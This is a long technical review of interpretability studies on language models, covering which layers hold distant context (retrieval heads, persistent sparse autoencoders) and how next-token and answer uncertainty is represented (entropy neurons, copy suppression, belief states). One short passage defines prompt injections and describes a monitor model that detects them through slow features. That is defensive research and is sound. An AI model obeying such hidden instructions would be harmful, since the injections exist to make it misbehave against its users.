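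In all three models, the middle layers gave the best results for contexts longer than 15 words. The deepest layers improved sharply as the context grew towards ten words, then got worse with longer contexts. Transformer-XL was the only model whose performance kept improving with more context.

If each successive layer drew its content from further back, we would expect extra words to help the deepest layers most. But comparing layers with brain recordings can reveal only content that resembles something in the brain. The deepest layers may still have carried the distant words in a format suited to the model's output, which a map to brain activity would miss. Cheng and Antonello later found that the match with brain activity peaked before the model shifted to prediction, which fits this explanation.

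In BERT, Toneva and Wehbe also replaced the learned attention in one layer at a time with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight. This made the deeper layers, except the output layer, worse at predicting brain activity, while the first six layers improved for contexts of up to 25 words. Choosing which words to attend to therefore seems to matter more for what BERT's deeper layers represent, at least for the part related to brain activity.

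### How retrieval heads work

A layer contains many attention heads, and most of them may have nothing to do with distant text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified the heads that copy information from far back. They used a hidden-sentence test, usually called "needle in a haystack", which works as follows:

1. Take a sentence, such as a tip to visit San Francisco's Dolores Park and eat a sandwich there, and insert it into a long text on other subjects.
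2. Ask a question that the model can answer only from that sentence.
3. For each token of the answer, find the position in the input to which each head gives the most attention.
4. Count the token as copied by a head if that position lies in the hidden sentence and contains the same token the model is writing.

The head's retrieval score for the test is

score = (tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied) / (tokens in the hidden sentence)

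A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. For each model, Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, which combined three hidden sentences, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in the text. A head with an average above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

About 3 to 6 per cent of heads passed this threshold, depending on the model, and the study's summary puts the share at under 5 per cent. Between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored zero. A head that attended to random positions would almost never land on the right token out of thousands, so the heads that pass must be responding to the content.

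However, the share is low partly because of the test itself. The test may miss a head that spreads its attention over the whole hidden sentence, or one that gathers the sentence's meaning without attending to the exact word the model is about to write.

Wu and colleagues switched these heads off to test whether models depend on them. Switching off the top 50, about 5 per cent of all heads, lowered every tested model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50, while switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When only the strongest heads were off, models often recovered part of the sentence, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more heads off, they gave fluent answers unrelated to the hidden sentence.

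Removing retrieval heads also impaired more realistic tasks, lowering Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 per cent. It hardly affected questions that the model answered directly from what it had learned in training. But when the model reasoned step by step before answering, its accuracy dropped considerably, probably because it has to keep retrieving information from the question and its own earlier steps. The heads therefore also matter when the text they retrieve is fairly close.

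Models seem to acquire these heads before they learn to handle long texts. The heads' scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in versions derived from it, even versions trained on much longer contexts. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, so particular heads can't be matched from one family to another.

The set of heads also depends on the scoring method. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured how much attention the words of a question give to the passages that contain the answer. The model doesn't have to copy any words. If Q is the question and D the relevant passages, a head's score is

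score = (1 / number of tokens in Q) · Σ attention from each token in Q to each token in D

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 heads by the new score were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Switching off the top 32 heads by the new score made the model fail almost completely on the hidden-sentence test. Switching off the top 32 copying heads caused a much smaller decline, even though they had been selected on that kind of test and Zhang and colleagues had selected theirs with 70 questions about long conversations.

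In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the difference between the two sets was clear when 16 heads were turned off but narrowed with 32. The two scores may pick out different steps of one process, with some heads finding the relevant passage while the model reads the question and others copying the words as it writes the answer.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve a model. They generated two answers to each of many ordinary user requests, one from the intact model and one with its retrieval heads switched off. They then trained the model to prefer the intact model's answers. For comparison, they repeated the procedure, switching off the same number of other heads instead. The table shows the average scores on HELMET, a benchmark for long texts, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

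| Heads switched off to produce the worse answers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Random heads, excluding retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

In Llama, retrieval heads produced a much larger gain than the other heads. In Qwen3, random heads did slightly better at this length, but retrieval heads were best or joint best on shorter inputs. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how concentrated retrieval is. When a few heads do most of the copying, switching them off changes the answers in a more specific way. When retrieval is spread over many heads, it is harder to assign to particular heads or layers.

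### Where retrieval heads lie

Zhou, Li and colleagues (*Full Attention Strikes Back*, 2026) mapped retrieval heads across two 48-layer versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, one for programming and one for reasoning. They inserted the same passage near the beginning and the end of a long document, and scored each head by the average share of attention that tokens in the later copy gave to the earlier copy.

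High-scoring heads appeared "almost exclusively in the latter half" of both models. This is the most direct evidence that fetching distant text is concentrated in later layers, although one of the three heads that Zhou and colleagues examined in detail is in layer 2. The table shows how many tokens it takes to make up 90 per cent of each of these three heads' attention, for three lengths of text.

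| Layer | Relative depth | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |
| 43 | 0.90 | 55 | 21 | 42 |

The head in layer 43 attends to a few specific tokens, while the one in layer 24 attends to a large part of the document. Both count as retrieval heads, but they would add very different content to the hidden state. Three heads are too few to show whether attention generally becomes more selective with depth.

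Zhou and colleagues suggest that retrieval comes late because early representations are still changing, while later ones are stable and rich enough in meaning to be matched over long distances. This is plausible for questions in natural language. The model has to combine the words of the question before it can find the sentence about San Francisco. In Bogdan's tests of the small model, even simple relations between two words did not become most readable until about 0.4 of the depth.

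The explanation is less convincing for their own test, because the two passages have identical wording. A head could find the earlier copy by matching the token sequence, which a transformer can do within its first few layers. Most of these heads may be in the second half of the model for some reason other than the difficulty of the match, or the few early heads may be the ones that use this simpler method.

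Other recent studies are only partly comparable. Zhang and colleagues, like Ma and Okazaki, selected heads by score regardless of layer, so their experiments show how important the heads are but don't test an effect of depth. Lee and colleagues found that blocking attention to earlier names in analogies did the most harm around the middle-to-upper layers. This broadly agrees with the Qwen3 result, although the names were only a few words away.

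Bogdan's buried sentences fit less well. Their content was most readable shortly before the middle of the large Llama model, while nearly all the retrieval heads in the Qwen3 models come after the middle. These results come from different models and different tasks. Bogdan's texts included no questions about the earlier sentence, so the model may have carried some of its content through the middle layers by default. Retrieval heads respond when later text depends on particular earlier content, and a model could do both at different depths.

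Most heads also appear not to need distant text. Zhou and colleagues kept full access for about 15 per cent of the heads, the retrieval heads, and restricted the others to the first four tokens and the last 8,192. Even the retrieval heads attended only to selected tokens during generation. After brief retraining, the model averaged 85.49 on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, with inputs of 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.23 for the original model.

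Retraining could have changed which heads fetch distant context, but it can't explain the whole result. RazorAttention, an earlier method that divides heads similarly without retraining, scored 85.11 with the same share of retrieval heads. Nearly all the heads with full access were in the latter half of the layers, so most early layers evidently don't need to attend beyond 8,192 tokens. But that window covers more than ten pages, so the experiment doesn't show which layers fetch content from earlier paragraphs.

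### Fetching without storing

A transformer doesn't have to carry distant content from token to token, because attention can reread earlier positions when the need arises. Leaving aside normalisation, the output of one head in layer ℓ at position t is

output(t) = Σ α(t, j) · V · h(j, ℓ−1)

where α(t, j) is the attention weight from position t to an earlier position j, h(j, ℓ−1) is the hidden state at position j after the previous layer, and V is a matrix that selects what the head passes on. While the model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer in a memory called the KV cache.

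A late layer can fetch distant content that earlier layers formed at the content's original position. Suppose that a text gives the day of a meeting at token 200 and a question about it appears at token 10,000. The hidden states of the 9,800 or so tokens in between need not contain the day, because a retrieval head in layer 30 can read it from token 200 when the model processes the question. The head reads what layers 1 to 29 have built at that position, which may be a representation of the whole sentence about the meeting.

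A probe at token 10,000 might then detect the distant context at every layer from 30 to the top, even though only layer 30 fetched it. Probing at token 5,000 might reveal nothing at any layer, even though the model could still answer.

An LSTM can use a token it has already read only through its state, so anything it may need later has to stay there. State-space models, a newer kind of network that also updates a state of fixed size, have the same constraint. The longer timescales in the upper layers of LSTMs are therefore evidence about storage, not about where a transformer would fetch the same information.

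How much of the earlier text a transformer attends to varies greatly with the current token. In one long passage studied by Zhou and colleagues, a retrieval head at the word "Galápagos" spread its attention over many related words, and 90 per cent of that attention covered about 8,000 tokens. On a question about a hidden sentence, two tokens accounted for 96.6 per cent. A summary of the earlier text fixed in advance would have to cover both cases, while attention can select the relevant tokens at each step.

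Fetching a passage also doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. Zhang and colleagues used the attention of selected heads to rank the chapters of books by their relevance to a claim. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the five highest-ranked chapters included 94.6 per cent of the relevant ones, compared with 98.2 per cent for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But when each model judged the claims using the chapters it had selected, the small one scored 24.4 and the large one 74.1.

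Transformers may still store some information about the past. The subject and language of a text, for example, are useful for nearly every prediction, and hidden states may also keep a belief state, which is a running estimate of the process generating the text. Carrying such information at every position could be more practical than looking it up each time.

### Fast and slow features in the same layer

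A single timescale for a whole layer can be misleading if the layer holds both passing details and lasting context. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into features and measured how long individual features last. They examined layer 8 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M and layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B.

Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state. Luo and colleagues measured how strongly the hidden state points in that direction when the feature is active and again τ tokens later. They then calculated

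persistence(τ) = ( strength after τ tokens − average strength ) / ( strength when active − average strength )

If the average strength is 2, the strength when active is 10 and the strength 20 tokens later is 4, the persistence after 20 tokens is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25. A value of 1 means the signal has not faded, and 0 means it has returned to its average.

Features faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in shuffled texts made of sentences from different documents. Past feature activity also helped reconstruct later hidden states in ordinary documents, while activity taken from the shuffled texts did not. The persistence therefore comes partly from the continuity of the whole document, not only from links between neighbouring words.

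A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token separately. The persistent version gives every feature a memory,

m(t) = λ · m(t−1) + (1 − λ) · a(t)

where a(t) is the feature's activity at the current token and λ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that the autoencoder learns for that feature. If λ is 0.5, the effect of one activation halves with each token. If λ is 0.99, it takes about 69 tokens to halve. The autoencoder learns a high value only if carrying the feature forward helps it to reconstruct later hidden states.

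Most features were fast, with a low λ, and a small minority were slow, with a high λ. The fast features responded mainly to individual tokens or their immediate surroundings, while the slow ones reflected the broader context. A linear probe that used only the slowest features identified a text's subject almost as well as one that used features selected using subject labels. Chien and colleagues had found a similar mixture of many fast units and a few slow ones in the top layer of an LSTM. The two layers in the newer study are at relative depths of 0.67 and 0.46, well below the top of their models, so content that lasts over many tokens isn't confined to the final layers.

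A slow feature doesn't necessarily show that the model remembers distant text. In an article about physics, new physics words keep appearing and could reactivate the same feature. Shuffling the sentences removes this repetition along with the distant context, so the control can't separate the two. The design that Chien and colleagues used for LSTMs could separate them if applied to a transformer. If the last few hundred tokens stayed the same and only the text before them changed, any difference in a feature at those tokens would have to come from the distant text. Comparing the size of that difference across layers would also show which layers hold the distant context.

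Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to make a model misbehave, come closer to such a test because they can occur once and have little to do with the surrounding text. In a case study with a language model that monitored texts for injections, slow features kept the injection detectable over long contexts, and intervening on those features changed the monitor's judgements. At least some slow features therefore seem to hold information that the model uses long after reading it.

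## Uncertainty about the next token

The other half of the common picture is that late layers represent uncertainty. For the next token this is partly true by construction, but the earliest layer from which the model's final uncertainty can be predicted may differ from the layers that determine it. For example, the early layers could already show that a text is hard to continue, while components in the last layer still adjust how much probability the top token gets.

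### Entropy and surprisal

If p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, the next-token entropy is

H = − Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if two tokens have half each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it can reach 15.6 bits, when all of them are equally likely.

The surprisal of the token x that in fact comes next is

s(x) = − log₂ p(x)

Entropy is the average surprisal of all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. It can be calculated before the next token appears, whereas surprisal depends on which token appears. The two differ most when the model gives one token a very high probability but a different token appears. For example, if the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the surprisal is 6.6 bits if the unlikely token comes next.

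### How early the final entropy becomes predictable

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) looks for signs of uncertainty in the path that hidden states follow from one token to the next. If the path is roughly straight, the model could predict what follows by extending it. This works less well when the path bends sharply, so the entropy of the next-token prediction should be higher.

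Let x(k) be the hidden state of token k at a given layer. The step to the next token and the angle between two successive steps are

v(k) = x(k+1) − x(k)

c(k) = arccos( v(k+1) · v(k) / ( |v(k+1)| |v(k)| ) )

The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give an angle of 0°. If the last point is (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90°. The contextual curvature at a token is the average of the three most recent angles, which depend on that token and the four before it.

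In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, average curvature fell from the early layers to a minimum around layer 23. Curvature also predicted next-token entropy best near that layer, and higher curvature went with higher entropy. The 32-layer Pythia-2.8B showed the same pattern. In versions of Pythia saved during training, the link between curvature and entropy was weak at first and strengthened sharply after about 0.7 per cent of training, when the paths also became straighter.

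The correlation was modest, peaking at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for at most about 2 per cent of the variation in entropy. King and colleagues point out that curvature reduces a hidden state with more than a thousand coordinates to a single number. For the same reason, the peak doesn't show that the middle layers hold the most information about uncertainty. The accuracy of a probe that reads the whole hidden state might vary quite differently across layers, and would probably be highest near the output.

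To test whether curvature affects entropy, the researchers shifted one token's hidden state at layer 21 of GPT-2 XL or layer 11 of Pythia, then ran the remaining layers. Each shift was a fifth as long as the step to the next token. They tried 300 shifts per token in each of several sets of directions. Shifts in arbitrary directions changed the curvature but did not reliably affect entropy, and neither did shifts along the directions in which hidden states vary most in general. Only shifts along the text's own path reliably affected entropy, and the effect was largest in the plane of the path's two most recent steps. Shifts in that plane that increased curvature tended to increase entropy.

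Most ways of bending the path had no reliable effect on the entropy, so bending alone is not enough to change it. A shift along the path may also change what the hidden state contains, for example by moving it back towards the previous token's hidden state. Later layers could be responding to this change in content rather than to the curvature. In Pythia's late layers, the relationship reversed, but shifts there also scrambled the ranking of possible next tokens, so King and colleagues don't treat the reversal as evidence about uncertainty.

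In a third experiment, they trained 12-layer models on 100 million tokens with an added penalty for curvature in layers 7 and 8. These models had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones on all three test datasets, while models trained with a reward for curvature had higher entropy on two of the three. All of them predicted held-out text about equally well. Their entropy could still differ because the training objective scores only the probability of the correct token, so models can divide the remaining probability differently and get the same score. Lower entropy therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence has become more accurate.

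Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found signs of uncertainty even earlier in the stack. They took 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the tokens within each text at every layer. They then compared it with the text's average surprisal,

average surprisal = − (1/N) Σ log p( x(i) | earlier tokens )

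In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, texts with higher average surprisal had higher intrinsic dimension from the early layers onwards.

This differs from the intrinsic dimension that Cheng and colleagues measured across the last tokens of many texts. Shuffling the words removes the peak across texts but makes the peak within a single text higher. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the tokens of a coherent text share a subject and therefore vary in fewer independent ways.

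They explain the link with surprisal through the last steps of the forward pass, where the last hidden states map linearly to logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. In Llama 3 8B, the dimension of the last hidden states correlated with that of the logits at 0.98. The dimension of the logits correlated with average entropy at 0.6, and average entropy was nearly equal to average surprisal. The explanation extends to the early layers because a text's dimension there correlates with its dimension in the last layer.

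The step from dimension to entropy is plausible but not proven for real models. In a simplified case where every way of dividing the probability among D tokens is equally likely, the average entropy, using natural logarithms, is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D) − 1

which is 1.93 for ten tokens and 4.19 for a hundred. Entropy then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of available options. Real logits are not distributed this evenly, and Viswanathan and colleagues leave the general case open.

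Their result concerns whole texts rather than single predictions. An unusual subject or a jumble of unrelated words could raise both a text's dimension and its surprisal. An early layer could reflect this without containing any information about how uncertain the model will be at a particular word. Curvature varies from token to token but is a weak predictor. The two studies show that some information related to final uncertainty is present well before the late layers, but they do not identify what sets the entropy.

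### Entropy neurons

A neuron in a feed-forward block multiplies a fixed set of output weights by its activation, which depends on the text, and adds the result to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer affect the prediction by raising or lowering the logits of particular tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how others change the entropy of the prediction while hardly favouring any token over another.

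Earlier researchers had noticed these entropy neurons in GPT-2 because the neurons' output weights are large but have little effect through the output matrix. This seemed contradictory because training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably doing something useful.

The explanation depends on the normalisation step just before the output matrix, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its own size. Suppose that the hidden state has a part u that the output matrix responds to and a part n, at right angles to u, that it ignores. Leaving aside some details of the normalisation,

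logits = c · W u / √( |u|² + |n|² )

where c is a constant. An entropy neuron enlarges n. This leaves W u unchanged but makes the denominator larger, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. For example, if |u| is 10 and |n| grows from 0 to 17.3, the denominator doubles from 10 to 20 and every logit halves.

| | Logits of three tokens | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 1.20 bits |
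| After | 1, 0.5, 0 | 51%, 31%, 19% | 1.47 bits |

The tokens keep their order, but the prediction is less confident. Raising a chatbot's temperature setting has the same effect.

For this to work, some directions of the hidden state must have almost no effect on the logits. This is surprising because GPT-2 Small's output matrix turns only 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions by how strongly they affect the logits. The effect dropped almost to zero for about the last dozen, and the entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively into those directions.

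To test the role of normalisation, they also replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's loss (its average surprisal). They then repeated the test with the divisor in the final normalisation held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in other models, the largest of which was LLaMA-2-7B.

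One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small hedges against confident mistakes. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity kept the surprisal from rising higher. When the model is confidently right, the same neuron makes the prediction slightly worse.

Stolfo and colleagues used repeated text to study where the neuron gets its signal. They gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. Entropy fell during the copy because the model could predict each token from the first occurrence. Limiting the neuron's activation to its average from the first occurrence reduced entropy by up to a further 70 per cent, which means the neuron had been making the model less confident.

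The neuron's activation depended on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The three strongest induction heads are in layers 5 and 6 of 12, counting from 0. When the researchers disabled them by making them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level in unrepeated text. The last layer therefore adjusts the entropy in response to repetition detected by heads near the middle of the model.

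The search also covered only the last layer, because the effect of neurons there on the output doesn't pass through other layers. A neuron in an earlier layer could write into the same ignored directions, and the residual stream could carry its contribution to the final normalisation. The experiments therefore show that the last layer adjusts the entropy, but they don't rule out that earlier layers do too.

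### Later tests of entropy neurons

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, provided a direct test by removing normalisation from GPT-2 models. The modified models divide every hidden state by the same fixed number instead of by a measure of that state's own size. The researchers replaced the normalisation steps one at a time and retrained the model briefly after each change. Without normalisation, entropy neurons should have no way of shrinking the logits.

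GPT-2 Medium had the same three strongest entropy neurons before and after its normalisation was removed. Replacing their activations with averages increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the modified model's. The modified model was also overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Both results fit the proposed mechanism, but retraining alone weakened the neurons' effect in a comparison model that kept its normalisation. The researchers also think overconfidence increased too much for the loss of entropy neurons to be the only cause.

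*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons hold back copying when a text contradicts what the model learned in training. In a typical prompt, the model read that Paris is the capital of Italy and then had to complete "Paris is the capital of". It could copy "Italy", answer "France" or give another answer.

Switching off 12 entropy neurons in Microsoft's Phi-1.5 moved a few answers towards copying. Among answers that had matched neither the text nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5 per cent changed to the copied answer, compared with 0.3 per cent when the researchers switched off random neurons. Among answers that had relied on the model's own knowledge, the figures were 0.4 and 0.2 per cent. The corresponding shift towards copying in Llama-3-8B was 6.2 per cent. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, switching off entropy neurons changed more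 answers than switching off about 99 per cent of random sets did. The evidence was weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where the figures were about 91 and 92.5 per cent.

The mechanism should have only small effects here, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top token as its answer, and shrinking all the logits equally can't change which token is on top. The answers that did change must have changed because of some other effect of these neurons, such as a slight direct influence on particular logits. The test therefore measures this side effect more than it measures the neurons' effect on entropy.

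Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, unlike those in GPT-2, have smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights don't reliably identify entropy neurons.

Training after pretraining, for example to make a model follow instructions, often changes how confident the model is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons are responsible. It found largely the same entropy neurons before and after this training, with very similar weights, and concluded that they cannot explain the change in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because a neuron's effect also depends on its activation, and further training could make the same neurons more or less active without changing their output weights.

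### Falling back on word frequency and suppressing copies

When a model has little to go on, a reasonable guess is that the next token will be a common one. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the higher the entropy, the closer the prediction came to the overall frequencies of tokens in the training data. They also found neurons in the last layer that control this distance, which they call token frequency neurons. These neurons change each token's logit in proportion to

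log(frequency of the token) − average log frequency

One of the neurons lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Yet this brings the prediction closer to the tokens' frequencies in the training data, because the model tends to overpredict common tokens. Suppose three tokens make up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the training data, and the model gives them probabilities of about 91, 7 and 2 per cent. Subtracting each token's log frequency from its logit changes the prediction to 70, 20 and 10 per cent and raises the entropy from 0.51 to 1.16 bits.

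Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons act directly on the logits, so they can change the tokens' ranking. During repetition, they affect the entropy more than randomly chosen neurons do.

Attention heads can lower confidence too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the second-to-last of its 12 layers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes it easier for "war" to win. The process has three steps:

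1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They removed everything else from the head's output and measured how far the model's predictions moved, then compared this with the change caused by replacing the head's direct output with its average. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary web text. It also improves the model's calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities better match how often it is right.

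Suppressing a copy doesn't always raise the entropy. The table shows an invented prediction for the "love and war" example, with the weight of "love" halved and then cut to a tenth, and the probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

| Suppression of "love" | "love" | "war" | Another word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 bits |
| Half | 43% | 43% | 14% | 1.45 bits |
| Nine tenths | 13% | 65% | 22% | 1.26 bits |

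Mildly suppressing the most likely token makes the model less certain, but strong suppression makes another token the most likely and leaves entropy slightly lower than before. The head therefore lowers confidence in a particular token, which may or may not increase overall uncertainty.

Copy suppression also makes it harder to find the layer that sets the entropy, because deleting a layer can underestimate its contribution to the model's confidence. If researchers disable the earlier heads that predict a copy, the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress. Its influence disappears too, so the output changes less than the importance of the disabled heads would suggest. On a task where the model had to name the right person in a sentence, two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of this compensation.

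### Do uncertain predictions form in different layers?

If a model needs more processing for difficult predictions, its uncertain answers might form in later layers than its certain ones. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions with five models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used the tuned lens to read the probability of each answer letter after every layer, ignoring all other tokens. They treated wrong answers as uncertain and right answers as certain.

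Kim and colleagues give the example of a question about which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands. The model wrongly chose palms covered with oil, with a probability of 35 per cent, over dry palms, with 27 per cent. Its confidence in the wrong answer was low in this example, as the method assumes.

The average probability of the chosen letter stayed low through the earlier layers, then rose abruptly at nearly the same layers for right and wrong answers. After the rise, the probability was consistently lower for wrong answers, meaning the model was less confident in them.

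Kim and colleagues also measured prediction depth, the layer from which the top answer no longer changes. If the top answers after six layers are A, C, A, C, C and C, the prediction depth is 4. Right and wrong answers most often settled at similar layers, though wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. They report that 97 per cent of the correlations between being wrong and settling late were positive and 80 per cent were below 0.3, but the shares in their table are 81 of 85 (95 per cent) and 58 of 85 (68 per cent). The tendency is consistent but mostly weak by either count.

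They suggest that more competent models may process uncertain answers differently. The evidence comes from comparing datasets within each model. For each dataset, they adjusted accuracy for guessing,

kappa = ( accuracy − chance ) / ( 1 − chance )

so 70 per cent accuracy on questions with four options gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the delay for wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model had a higher kappa. The trend narrowly missed significance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and was absent in the two larger models. "Competence" here means doing well on a particular dataset, and the results don't show that more capable models adapt more.

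Guessing could produce this trend by itself. Suppose a model settles on an answer at layer 18 when it can answer without guessing and at layer 20 when it guesses, whatever the dataset. If it can answer 20 per cent of four-option questions without guessing, it also guesses another 20 per cent correctly. Half of its right answers are then guesses, so right answers settle at layer 19 on average, one layer before wrong ones. If it can answer 80 per cent without guessing, only about 6 per cent of its right answers are guesses, and the gap grows to 1.9 layers. Kappa rises from 0.2 to 0.8 between the two cases, although the model processes uncertainty in the same way in both.

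The same problem affects the main result, because lucky guesses make the right answers look more like the wrong ones. Sorting questions by the entropy of the final prediction would separate certain from uncertain answers more directly. The format may also favour a fixed schedule, because the model has to express every answer as a letter. The abrupt rise could mark the layers that convert an answer the model has already reached into "A" or "C".

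The study is good evidence against a large difference in timing between right and wrong answers in these models. Hidden states may still carry information about uncertainty before the rise, and Kim and colleagues cite other work that found such information. The study also tested only uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. Uncertainty can also arise because a text has several good continuations, even when the model has all the relevant knowledge, and it may develop differently across the layers in such cases.

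### Belief states

Next-token entropy measures uncertainty about only one token, but there can also be uncertainty about things that matter much later in the text. Suppose a novel has reached the end of a trial. In one version, the evidence in earlier chapters makes a guilty verdict 90 per cent likely. In the other, the evidence is balanced. Both versions continue with "The judge stood up and", and in both the next word is equally likely to be "looked" or "read".

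| | Strong evidence earlier | Balanced evidence earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | "looked" 50%, "read" 50% | "looked" 50%, "read" 50% |
| Entropy of the next word | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Probability of a guilty verdict | 90% | 50% |
| Entropy when the verdict comes | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |

An ideal reader of a book about a trial would track the probability of a guilty verdict, even though it makes no difference to the next word. This probability is part of the reader's belief state, the set of probabilities for the possible situations behind the text. It summarises evidence from several chapters back and determines how uncertain the verdict is. Here distant context and uncertainty are the same quantity, so it makes little sense to ask which layers hold each.

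Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers trained on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and outputs a symbol at each step. Because the researchers knew the hidden Markov model, they could calculate the correct belief state after every symbol. A linear map recovered these belief states from the residual stream.

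In one of the processes, different belief states could lead to the same next-symbol probabilities, as in the two versions of the novel. The last layer alone did not represent all the distinctions between these belief states, but the layers together did. This makes sense because the last layer only has to provide what the next prediction requires. Attention at later positions can still draw on the hidden states of earlier layers, so the other distinctions remain available to the model.

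If large language models work the same way, a probe on the last layer could miss both the content of distant text and the uncertainty that depends on it, while probes on earlier layers might find them. This is a conjecture for models trained on ordinary text, where nobody can calculate the correct belief state for comparison. A large model also may not track the likely verdict at every word, since its attention heads can retrieve the evidence when it predicts the verdict.

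## Uncertainty about whether an answer is correct

A model can be uncertain about the next token but confident in its answer, or give a wrong answer with little uncertainty. Suppose someone asks two models which country Lake Vänern is in. The correct answer is Sweden. The figures below are invented.

| | Probabilities of the first token | Entropy | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | "Sweden" 50%, "It" 50% | 1 bit | 100% |
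| Second model | "Norway" 97%, "Sweden" 3% | 0.19 bits | 3% |

The first model is uncertain only about the wording, because an answer that starts with "It" continues as "It is in Sweden". The second has much lower entropy, but its answer is almost certainly wrong. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) call uncertainty about wording syntactic and uncertainty about content semantic. They also show a real case in which a model confidently gives the wrong answer when asked which instrument Terence Blanchard plays. Entropy neurons could make such a prediction less peaked without correcting it.

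### Missing knowledge and open continuations

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty arises when a text can continue in several ways, however much the model has learned. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) illustrate both in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model's uncertainty probably comes from not having learned the answer. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, so even an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would remain uncertain.

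In ordinary text, nobody knows the true probabilities of the next token, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions as a substitute. They ran LLaMA 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on new Wikipedia articles and selected tokens where its entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They then ran LLaMA 30B or 65B on the same text. If the larger model's entropy was close to zero, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If it was also between 2 and 3 bits, they counted the uncertainty as aleatoric.

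With the 30B model as the reference, a linear probe on the small model's hidden states separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random token from one group above a random token from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Hidden states from the middle layers worked best, although other layers sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of text.

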